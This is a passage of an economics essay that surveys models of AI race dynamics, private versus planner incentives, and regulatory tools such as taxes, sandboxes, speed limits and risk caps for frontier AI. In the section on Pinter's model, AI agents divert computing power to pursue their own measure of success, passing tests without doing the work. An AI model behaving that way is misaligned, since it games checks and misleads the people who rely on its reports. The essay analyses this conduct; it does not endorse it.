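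Converting the 6 percent into dollars also requires knowing how much computing goes to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73 percent of one leading AI company's spending on computing is for something other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic uses about that share for research, its safety work uses roughly $1.8 billion of computing a year, not including salaries. Some of this work probably also improves the products, so not all of that spending is a cost of safety.

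Together with the philanthropic grants, that makes about $3.5 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of Jones's $310 billion. Including the other AI companies would raise the total, but even $10 billion would be only about 3 percent of Jones's figure.

### Could research absorb so much money?

The AI safety field could not spend $310 billion a year any time soon. R&D World puts Anthropic's entire research and development budget at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the drug company Merck spent on its ongoing research. At that rate, $310 billion a year would fund about 16 research programs the size of Anthropic's. The grantmakers in the bulletin have about 110 staff in total, so each staff member would have to give away nearly $3 billion a year.

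AI companies can increase spending on computing power faster than spending on staff. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic gave a third of its research computing to safety, that share would be worth about $10 billion a year, far less than $310 billion.

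Gan examines where extra computing power for safety should come from. He again models 18 months of rapid progress, in which a company starts with half of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5 percent on safety and the rest on serving customers. If a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period, the computing power this frees can go to safety, with more of it early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with.

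The best source of extra computing power for safety research depends on what happens to the company's chips when the period of rapid progress ends. If customers can use the chips at once, delay loses a lot of value, and taking the computing power from customers sacrifices less than slowing capability research. If customers can't, some of the computing power should come from capability research. Capability research is also the better source for a company that already uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power on it, as the company with the 73 percent figure may do. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research succeeds. In his model, learning also depends on the share of computing power that safety receives, not the amount, so the model can't be used to tell whether $310 billion would achieve more than $10 billion.

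Jones does not say how to spend the money, but his slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible strategies. Much of the cost of these strategies could be lost output, like the 4 percent of GDP lost during the pandemic, and this would not require extra researchers. If AI were raising GDP by 4 percent a year, a three-month delay would leave GDP about 1 percent lower than without the delay.

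## Do private developers move faster than the planner would?

In practice, companies and governments decide how fast to develop AI, and they may ignore some of the harm they risk. Jones's simple model can show how much this matters, although Jones does not use it this way. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 2 percent annual risk of extinction, so the planner never starts. A developer who counts only half of the lives lost treats the risk as 1 percent a year and runs the AI for 40 years under log utility (γ = 1), or for 4.5 years if γ is 2. The true risk is still 2 percent a year, so the chance of extinction is 55 percent over the 40 years and about 9 percent over the 4.5 years.

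Developers may also ignore some of the gains, because customers and imitators get part of the benefit of most inventions. The stopping rule then becomes

v(c\*) = (share of gains counted / share of deaths counted) × g/δ.

The table shows how long different developers would run the AI, with growth at 10 percent.

| What the developer counts | δ = 1%, γ = 1 | δ = 1%, γ = 2 | δ = 2%, γ = 1 | δ = 2%, γ = 2 |
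|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gains, all deaths (the planner) | 40 years | 4.5 years | never | never |
| All gains, half the deaths | 140 years | 11 years | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Half the gains, half the deaths | 40 years | 4.5 years | never | never |
| Half the gains, all deaths | never | never | never | never |

A developer who ignores half of the gains and half of the harm makes the same choice as the planner. So does a selfish person who receives an average share of the gains, because that person also bears an average share of the risk of death. Selfishness leads to too much risk only when the person deciding gets a larger share of the gains than of the harm. AI developers probably meet this condition, because whoever controls the leading AI might become far richer than everyone else, while extinction would harm everyone.

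### Firms that ignore part of the damage

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the firm in each sector keeps everything it produces with the new technology but bears only part of the damage after a disaster. The planner waits to adopt until the damage threshold D\* passes the total damage, while a firm adopts once D\* passes the part it bears.

Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, assume that the damage firms count is the square root of the total damage, with both measured as multiples of the sector's output. If the technology could do damage worth four times output, firms count only twice output. In the slower-growth case, firms and the planner both begin in year 18, because damage in the safest sector equals output and firms there count all of it. After that, firms move much faster. By year 30, 92 percent of sectors use the new technology, compared with 29 percent on the planner's path. Firms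 finish by year 31 and the planner by year 43. In the faster-growth case, firms finish by year 41 and the planner by year 59.

If a disaster struck in year 30, the sectors unable to switch back would do annual damage equal to 143 percent of the economy's output, compared with 27 percent on the planner's path.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Suppose a disaster in social media would do damage equal to 4 times the sector's output, with the companies bearing only 1.2 times output. In a second sector, the damage would be 1.5 times output and firms would bear 1.4. With slower growth, the planner would let the second sector adopt after about 24 years and social media after about 40. Left to themselves, firms would adopt after 21 years in social media and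 23 in the safer second sector.

These firms never adopt later than the planner would, because in the model they keep all of their output. In a sector with damages of twice its output, the planner adopts after 29 years, while a firm that counts the square root of that damage adopts after 23. But if a tenth of the new technology's output went to customers or imitators, and the firm still kept everything it made with the old technology, it would wait 34 years. A small loss of benefits can therefore outweigh a large amount of ignored damage, at least when the new technology is only slightly better than the old one.

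### Racing for a prize

Firms in different sectors of that economy have no reason to race each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models developers who do. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's AI may cause a disaster that hurts every team. In this model, more teams or more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely.

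Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes doom but delays its arrival. When an industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

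In the model, firms in a market above a critical size keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. As a simplified example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 if doom occurs, and each firm is equally likely to win.

1. With two firms and a 20 percent chance of doom, each firm expects 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20.
2. With three firms, each spends less on safety and the chance of doom rises to 25 percent. Each firm now expects 0.75 × 33.3 − 25 = 0, so three is the critical size.
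3. With four firms and a 30 percent chance of doom, each expects 0.7 × 25 − 30 = −12.5.
4. A firm that quit would still face the 25 percent risk from the other three and would have no chance of winning, so it would expect −25. All four therefore stay in.

A planner who added up only the four firms' payoffs would stop this race, because the expected prize is 70 and the expected losses total 120. The public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda making the same argument for racing, that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the danger and ask for regulation but keep building.

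In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, and extra resources bring it soon enough that they can put more into safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI would rather delay it, but extra resources shorten the delay they can achieve by holding back, so they may as well put more into winning.

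### How much of the haste comes from rivalry?

Competing firms hurry because each ignores some of the danger it creates and each wants to beat the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures both effects in a model of a period of rapid AI progress. Three labs choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. A lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning a commercial prize.

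Competing labs spend half of their computing power on this research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule that maximized their combined profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer an extra month must make the world before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, a month of delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving profits later. A competing lab requires 8.3 points:

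- 0.25 points for later profits
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger from its own research
- 7.5 points because delay makes it less likely to win the prize

The prize appears to explain nearly all of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that competing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, then chose how much a head start matters so that the model produced that figure. The prize's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap, but the prize accounts for only 39 percent if labs already count all of the danger from their own research. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. It falls to 44 percent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, which makes ignored danger the larger cause.

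In this model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan assumes here that splitting the industry among more labs does not itself add danger. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in his examples.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that extra competitors have the opposite effect. Players compete by doing more of an unsafe activity, which threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. They all end up at the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, so the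 disagreement is about what kind of race AI development is. Whether a third or fourth developer adds danger depends on the kind of race, but a second developer adds danger in all of these models.

### Does a larger catastrophe make rivals more careful?

A bigger danger makes every planner more cautious, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't have this effect on rivals who fear coming second. In the paper's model, two players, which could be countries or companies, each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of building it and takes most or all of its value. If the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same loss.

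Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, costs 1 trillion dollars to build, and would cost each player 50 trillion dollars if it went wrong. The winner gets a value of V trillion dollars from it, and the loser gets nothing.

1. A player who deploys expects 0.9V − 5 − 1.
2. A player whose rival deploys first expects −5.
3. The loss of 5 appears in both and cancels out, so each player wants to go first once 0.9V is more than 1, which means V is above 1.1.
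4. Deploying has a positive expected value for the winner only if V is above 6.7.
5. The planner counts both players' losses, so 0.9V has to exceed 1 + 10, and V has to be above 12.2.

In general, with a probability p that the AGI is safe, a building cost I and a loss D to each player, the planner's threshold is

V = [I + 2(1 − p)D] / p.

If the possible loss doubles to 100 trillion for each player, the planner's threshold rises to 23.3, while the rivals still deploy at 1.1. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which rivals deploy despite a negative expected value, and this range grows with the size of the catastrophe.

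The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. If both could trust each other to wait, waiting would be worth zero instead of −5, and neither would deploy until V reached 6.7. When V is between 1.1 and 6.7, the players might either both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. A larger possible loss widens the range in which they can agree to wait. Even players who trust each other would deploy earlier than the planner would, because each ignores the other's loss.

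Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so rivals should expect each other to continue. He contrasts his model with RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which looks at the choice before a race begins and finds that cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), a summary of work by Roussel and colleagues, similarly concludes that under certain conditions, self-interested countries may prefer a ban on superintelligence to a race. The disagreement is therefore about whether a country that stopped could expect its rival to stop too.

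Mistrust can make matters worse than in the basic example. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 percent. Letting the rival go first now has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 6 for deploying. This player would deploy to stop the rival even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies reason this way. If both players believe their own AGI is the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

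### When firms can slow down together

Firms can watch each other and change course, which models with a single decision leave out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed continuously, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a yearly risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

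Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow 5 percent a year if both firms race and 2.5 percent if both stay within what is safe. If the hazard outside the safe range is constant, there are three possible outcomes:

- Below 2.5 percent a year, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger.
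- Between 2.5 and 5 percent, they may either race or slow down together. Both would be better off slowing down, except at the lower limit.
- Above 5 percent, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

A large enough danger can therefore restrain competing firms even without a regulator, but it has to be much larger than the danger that would stop Jones's planner. These firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, whereas the planner values a year of life at six years of consumption. If racing raised everyone's consumption growth by the same 2.5 percentage points, the planner would refuse to race at any annual extinction risk above about 0.4 percent. At 1 percent, the firms would race even though the planner would slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted some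 of society's losses, which might include the lives of their owners and employees.

Slowing down together is harder if firms can hide their progress. A firm that can develop a stronger AI in secret for months before releasing it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, cooperation may therefore fail if the delay is too long. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot restart, firms also go further and take more risk when detection is slow. In the July version of the paper, firms race until disaster strikes if they have little confidence that their rivals are rational.

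In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model, however, disasters become more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Teams in that model choose once and cannot respond later, so a team that learns it is close behind a rival can only cut safety to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up if a rival does, and that threat helps keep both slow. Openness is therefore more likely to help if AI companies can still change their plans when they see what others are doing.

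### Investors who ignore wages and shared risk

Private incentives can lead to too much AI even when nobody is racing. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms' owners invest in computing power and hand it to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to pursue their own measure of success, for example by passing a test without doing the work it was meant to check. The more computing power they divert, the higher the chance of an economy-wide loss.

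Falling wages partly limit the diversion. Workers and AI complement each other in this model, so when agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, and agents that care partly about profits return to it.

Each investor is too small to affect wages or the shared risk, and so ignores both. When all of them expand together, three things happen:

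1. Wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more computing power.
2. The greater risk of a loss lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the agents' own measure of success, so they divert still more.
3. The loss itself becomes more likely for everyone.

A planner who took these effects into account would invest somewhat less than the market does. But Pinter constructs a two-sector example in which the market invests too little in one sector. More AI in the device sector raises the price of software, because final products need both devices and software. Useful work in the software sector then pays better, and diversion there falls by more than it rises in the device sector. Whether the market invests too much or too little therefore depends on how the sectors are connected.

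It is unclear how large the problem is in practice. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little extra risk for now. These estimates cannot replace measurements, and AI models are an odd source for how often AI misbehaves.

### When profit favors caution

Competition often rewards safety because customers dislike products that leak data or give dangerous advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts this for many kinds of accident but argues that it fails for catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that preventing them gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals. A company's good record on everyday problems is therefore weak evidence about how it handles extinction risk.

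Developers also risk their own lives, and Jones's model implies that the richest people should be the most cautious. Competitors might therefore stop once they are rich enough. That is less likely if winning brings power or status, because extra power or status may not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

The benefits to others are a more important reason why private developers might be too slow, and most of the race models leave them out. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined profits, so it ignores the people who would die and the customers who would benefit from better AI. Tan's planner counts only the two players. Suppose, in the example with a 50 trillion dollar loss, that ten other countries would each lose the same amount if AGI went wrong. If they gained nothing from safe AGI, the planner's threshold would rise from 12 to 68. If they together gained nine times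 as much as the winner, it would instead fall to 6.8.

In this case, two players who trusted each other to wait would deploy at almost exactly the planner's threshold, because they would ignore most of the harm and most of the benefit, and the two errors would nearly cancel. Players who fear coming second would still deploy at 1.1, far too early. The planner's threshold would fall that low only if the other countries gained about 60 times as much as the winner.

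## Which rules bring private choices closer to the planner's?

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt a new technology too early because other people would suffer part of the damage from a disaster. A government could correct this by charging each firm for the harm it ignores, but would need to know how large that harm is. Other economists have looked for rules that work when the government knows less.

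### A tax on use

Acemoglu and Lensman's tax applies to each year that a sector uses the new technology before a disaster. Let D_i be the total damage a disaster would do and d_i the part the firm would bear, both as multiples of the sector's output. The right tax is then

μλη · (D_i − d_i) · Q_N / (ρ − g_N).

As in the adoption rule, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster traps the sector. The rest is the present value of the damage that other people would suffer from then on. A firm that pays this tax faces the same costs as the planner, so it adopts on the same date.

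In a sector where the damage would be four times output and the firm would bear half of it, with 2.6 percent growth, an untaxed firm would adopt after 29 years, while the planner would wait 40.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Tax as a share of the sector's output | Tax, with output in year 0 set at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 8% | 30% | 0.51 |
| 40 | 3% | 12% | 0.33 |
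| 60 | 1% | 4% | 0.21 |

In year 29, the firm would gain 16 percent of what the new technology produces by switching, but the tax takes 20 percent, so the firm waits.

Growing capability pushes the tax up, because damage grows with output, while years without a disaster push it down. The tax's growth rate is g_N − λ(1 − μ), which starts at −1.4 percent a year in this example. If people initially put the chance of a disaster at 30 percent and the technology grew by 3.8 percent a year, the tax would rise for about six years before falling. If a coming disaster took 50 years to arrive on average, people would learn so slowly that the tax would rise forever.

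A tax that the government collected only after a disaster would be less credible. By then, firms that could switch back would have done so and the others would be stuck, so collecting the tax would not change any firm's choice of technology.

To set the right tax, the government must know the chance of a disaster, how likely each sector is to get stuck with the technology, and the total damage and the firm's share of it in every sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less detail. It can work if firms would adopt in the right order but too soon, because the government can then set the tax at each date to match the harm that firms ignore in the sector that should adopt next.

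A single tax rate for all sectors fails when sectors would adopt the technology in the wrong order. In the earlier example, social media companies ignore damage worth 2.8 times output, while firms in the safer sector ignore damage worth only 0.1 times output, so the right tax per unit of output is 28 times higher in social media. Under any single tax, social media adopts first because its firms have less to lose. A tax high enough to keep social media from adopting until year 40, as the planner would want, therefore delays the safer sector at least 16 years too long.

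### Barring the most dangerous sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with damages below some threshold may use the technology freely, and the rest may not use it until a set date. In the same example, the government could bar social media until year 40 and leave the safer sector unrestricted. The safer sector would then adopt in year 23, only about a year earlier than the planner would choose.

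Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some sandbox is better than doing nothing. The government only has to know which sectors are the most dangerous and roughly when the risk will be low enough. They think this is realistic, since the European Union's AI Act already has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and hiring.

A sandbox is a blunt policy because it lifts the ban on every barred sector on the same day. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growth case, if the ban ended in year 35, all of those sectors would adopt the technology at once, although the planner would still keep half of all sectors out. Adding a tax would slow adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that the two policies work better together.

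### When developers know more than the regulator

In that model, firms and the government have the same evidence about the danger, but AI companies probably know much more than any regulator about their unreleased systems. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) therefore study a regulator who cannot tell what a firm is learning, or how, and look for the rule whose worst-case result is best.

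A made-up example shows why private learning can be dangerous. Society gains 1 from a technology if it is safe and loses 9 if it is harmful. A firm also gains 1 if it is safe but loses only 2 if it is harmful. The firm will therefore go ahead if the chance of harm is below one third, while society would want it to go ahead only if the chance is below one tenth.

1. If harm is 40 percent likely, the firm expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so it does nothing.
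2. The firm then gets a test that catches 30 percent of harmful technologies. If the technology passes, the chance of harm falls to 32 percent and the firm goes ahead.
3. The firm's expected gain from this plan is 0.6 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.04. Society's is 0.6 − 0.28 × 9 = −1.92.

The test has made society much worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of learning "weak optimism". The firm grows confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same information would still want to stop. This happens when harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without strict regulation, learning a little can leave society worse off than learning nothing.

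The proposed solution is a limit on how far the firm may develop or deploy the technology, with no tax below the limit. The regulator loosens or tightens the limit as its own evidence changes. In the example, a regulator who thinks harm is 40 percent likely allows nothing, so the weak test does no damage. A regulator who thinks it is 5 percent likely lets the firm proceed. If the firm then privately learns that the chance of harm is above one third, it stops, as society would want. A tax could make it stop after much milder bad news, when continuing was still worthwhile.

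The regulator needs its own estimate of the danger and of what society would gain or lose, but it doesn't have to know what the firm has learned or how much harm the firm ignores. The result also requires the firm to be more willing to take risks than the regulator. A firm that ignores most of the benefits to other people might stop too early, and a limit would not keep it going.

### Limits on quantity and limits on speed

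In *Robust Technology Regulation*, all the evidence comes from developing or using the technology, so nobody learns anything by waiting. The rule is therefore a quantity limit. For example, it might allow a million users until the regulator sees the results, then ten million if they are good.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, evidence also comes with time. The best rule therefore sets a maximum level for each date, such as a million users this year and three million next year, and adjusts later maximums as evidence arrives. The regulator sets this schedule by working out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The rule limits only the level a firm has reached by each date, so a firm that has held back can speed up until it reaches the current maximum.

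Koh and Sanguanmoo say that if the technology also becomes safer over time, the best rule is still a speed limit, with a schedule that accounts for the improvement.

Neither rule requires the regulator to keep a promise it would later prefer to break. Under many other rules, a firm could halt development to try to win easier terms. Under these limits, a firm that stops early reveals that its private news is bad. Because the firm tolerates more risk than the regulator, the regulator would also want it to stop and has no reason to offer easier terms. A firm that goes as far as the limit allows may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator cannot safely relax the rule on that basis.

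Other rules can give the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. With quantity limits, it would be tempted to alter the terms to find out what the firm knows. Any rule that matches the speed limit's guarantee must set the same maximums, but it might also pay the firm to keep going below them. Once the firm had started, the regulator would do better to cancel those payments so that the firm would stop sooner on bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in each model only one rule gives the guarantee without the regulator having to commit to it in advance, though for the speed limit the proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

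The regulator here assumes the worst only about what the firm knows and wants, and still uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is harmful. Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't recommend it for most policies, but this narrower use avoids the main problem with a planner who always assumes the highest plausible hazard. For frontier AI, where developers have so much private information, a limit seems a better starting point than a tax.

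### Tests and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose planner first tries an AI system on a few people, find that requiring tests or official approval is not enough to make developers behave like the planner. If tests are cheap, however, mandatory testing combined with legal liability for harm comes close to the planner's choice, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage.

This example shows why the combination can work. Releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and to society. The system has a 2 percent chance of causing damage of 1,000, but the developer can pay at most 100. A test that costs 2 would reveal the danger.

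- **Liability alone:** If the developer skips the test and releases the system, it expects 10 − 2 = 8. Testing first is worth 0.98 × 10 − 2 = 7.8, so it skips the test. Society expects to lose 10.
- **A mandatory test alone:** The developer learns whether the system is dangerous, but still earns 10 by releasing it if it is.
- **Both:** If the test reveals the danger, releasing the system would cost the developer 100 for a gain of 10, so it holds the system back. Society expects to gain 7.8.

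Liability works only if the courts or the regulator can trace the harm to the system, which may be hard for something like disinformation. No one can be held liable after extinction, and a company that expects any large catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to care how large the catastrophe is. For the most extreme risks, the regulator would need the power to block the release.

### Plans to pace frontier AI

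In 2026 several people in the AI field proposed more specific rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause.

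The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
3. A ban on using any model for AI research until it is, say, nine months old.
4. A cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

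The group prefers the fourth option if governments can make it work, because it rewards companies for reducing danger in any way they can. The cap is still very lenient by the planner's standards, since it allows a risk of about 30 percent a year with three companies. If losing control of AI is as bad as extinction, Jones's planner would accept that risk only if the economy grew by more than 200 percent a year. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and bases its figure on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

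### Can a risk cap and a deadline both hold?

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. As in Gan's other models, a company starts with half of its computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety and the rest on serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, a month of it lowers the hazard of all later models by 8.3 percent. Moving all computing power to safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

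Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which is nearly six halvings.
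2. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
3. It has 30 months: the original 18, plus a delay of up to 12 before a rival might catch up.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

The company also has to develop the AI in those 30 months. In Gan's solution, it devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, while capabilities stand still. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, leaving 87.5 percent for safety.

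This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work if safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed.

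Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, a severe early loss that the 13 percent figure doesn't show. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling anyway, and the replay depends on that growth, but a company with no customers might be unable to pay for it. A regulator confident that safety research is as productive as assumed could choose a milder plan, with 7.5 months of learning and some service during the replay. That plan gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services and also leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

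Gan took the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the one-year delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as illustrations. In the same example, the project guessed that a risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have that effect. These numbers are judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

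In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In Gan's model, that outcome depends on how productive safety research is and whether early lessons still apply to later systems. If half of what researchers learn loses its value by the end, AI turns out well in the replay only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

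A cap on the monthly hazard gives only a weak guarantee, even if the hazard never exceeds it. Staying at the cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would produce a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than under full-speed deployment. The plan's actual risk is much lower because the hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the period would match the planner's goal more closely.

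### Rules that inspectors can check

With minimum computing shares, the date of each advance is predictable, but the danger depends on how well safety research works. A risk cap limits the danger but makes the dates uncertain, since development has to wait until the danger is low enough. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's version of the cap would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. It would also raise the total risk by about 7 points, because the company would spend so long operating dangerous models.

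Gan compares the proposals under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | What inspectors have to check | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing shares | How the company uses its computing power | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety work is real | 21 to 68 points lower |
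| Only older models may do AI research | Which models the researchers use | from 36 points lower to 12 higher |
| Monthly risk cap | The hazard itself | from 74 points lower to 24 higher |

The cap has both the best and the worst possible results, and it is the hardest rule to check. Minimum computing shares are safer for a regulator that doesn't know how well safety research works, but they can also backfire. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed development by a year would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent.

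Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety work. A company that secretly used the computing power meant for this work to improve its products would then be helping its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make that work less useful.

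A legal requirement can be weak if the agency enforcing it is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI plan for a US government body to test every frontier model before release. The testers could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's quantity limit, by contrast, a regulator that had learned nothing new would leave the limit unchanged.

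### Rivals outside the rule

None of these rules binds a foreign competitor. Acemoglu and Lensman leave races out, Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single firm, and Gan represents the rival only by the 12-month limit on delay. Under that limit, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as assumed for any rule to keep both promises. The minimum would rise to 78 percent if the lead were only four months, and fall to 22 percent if an international agreement allowed five extra years.

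The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The group suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Companies that expected this would have a reason to stay ready to race, and the safety plan might end just as the most dangerous systems arrived.

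Amodei's September plan combines slower development at home, continued limits on chip exports, and talks with China about AI safety. The talks could gain far more time than domestic rules, but they require two governments to agree and to check on each other.

### Who writes the rules

Companies may also shape regulation to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's first essay, but according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, his later proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

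Some rules are easier to manipulate than others. If each sector had its own tax, the social media companies in the earlier example could avoid almost all of theirs by persuading the government that they would bear most of the damage themselves. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure risk assessors and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Computing shares leave less room for judgment and apply equally to every frontier company.

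Who benefits from a speed limit also depends on its design. A cap on the capability any company may reach by a given date holds back the leader first and lets others catch up, while a cap on how fast each company may improve protects the leader's position.

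## How well are the models' inputs known for AI?

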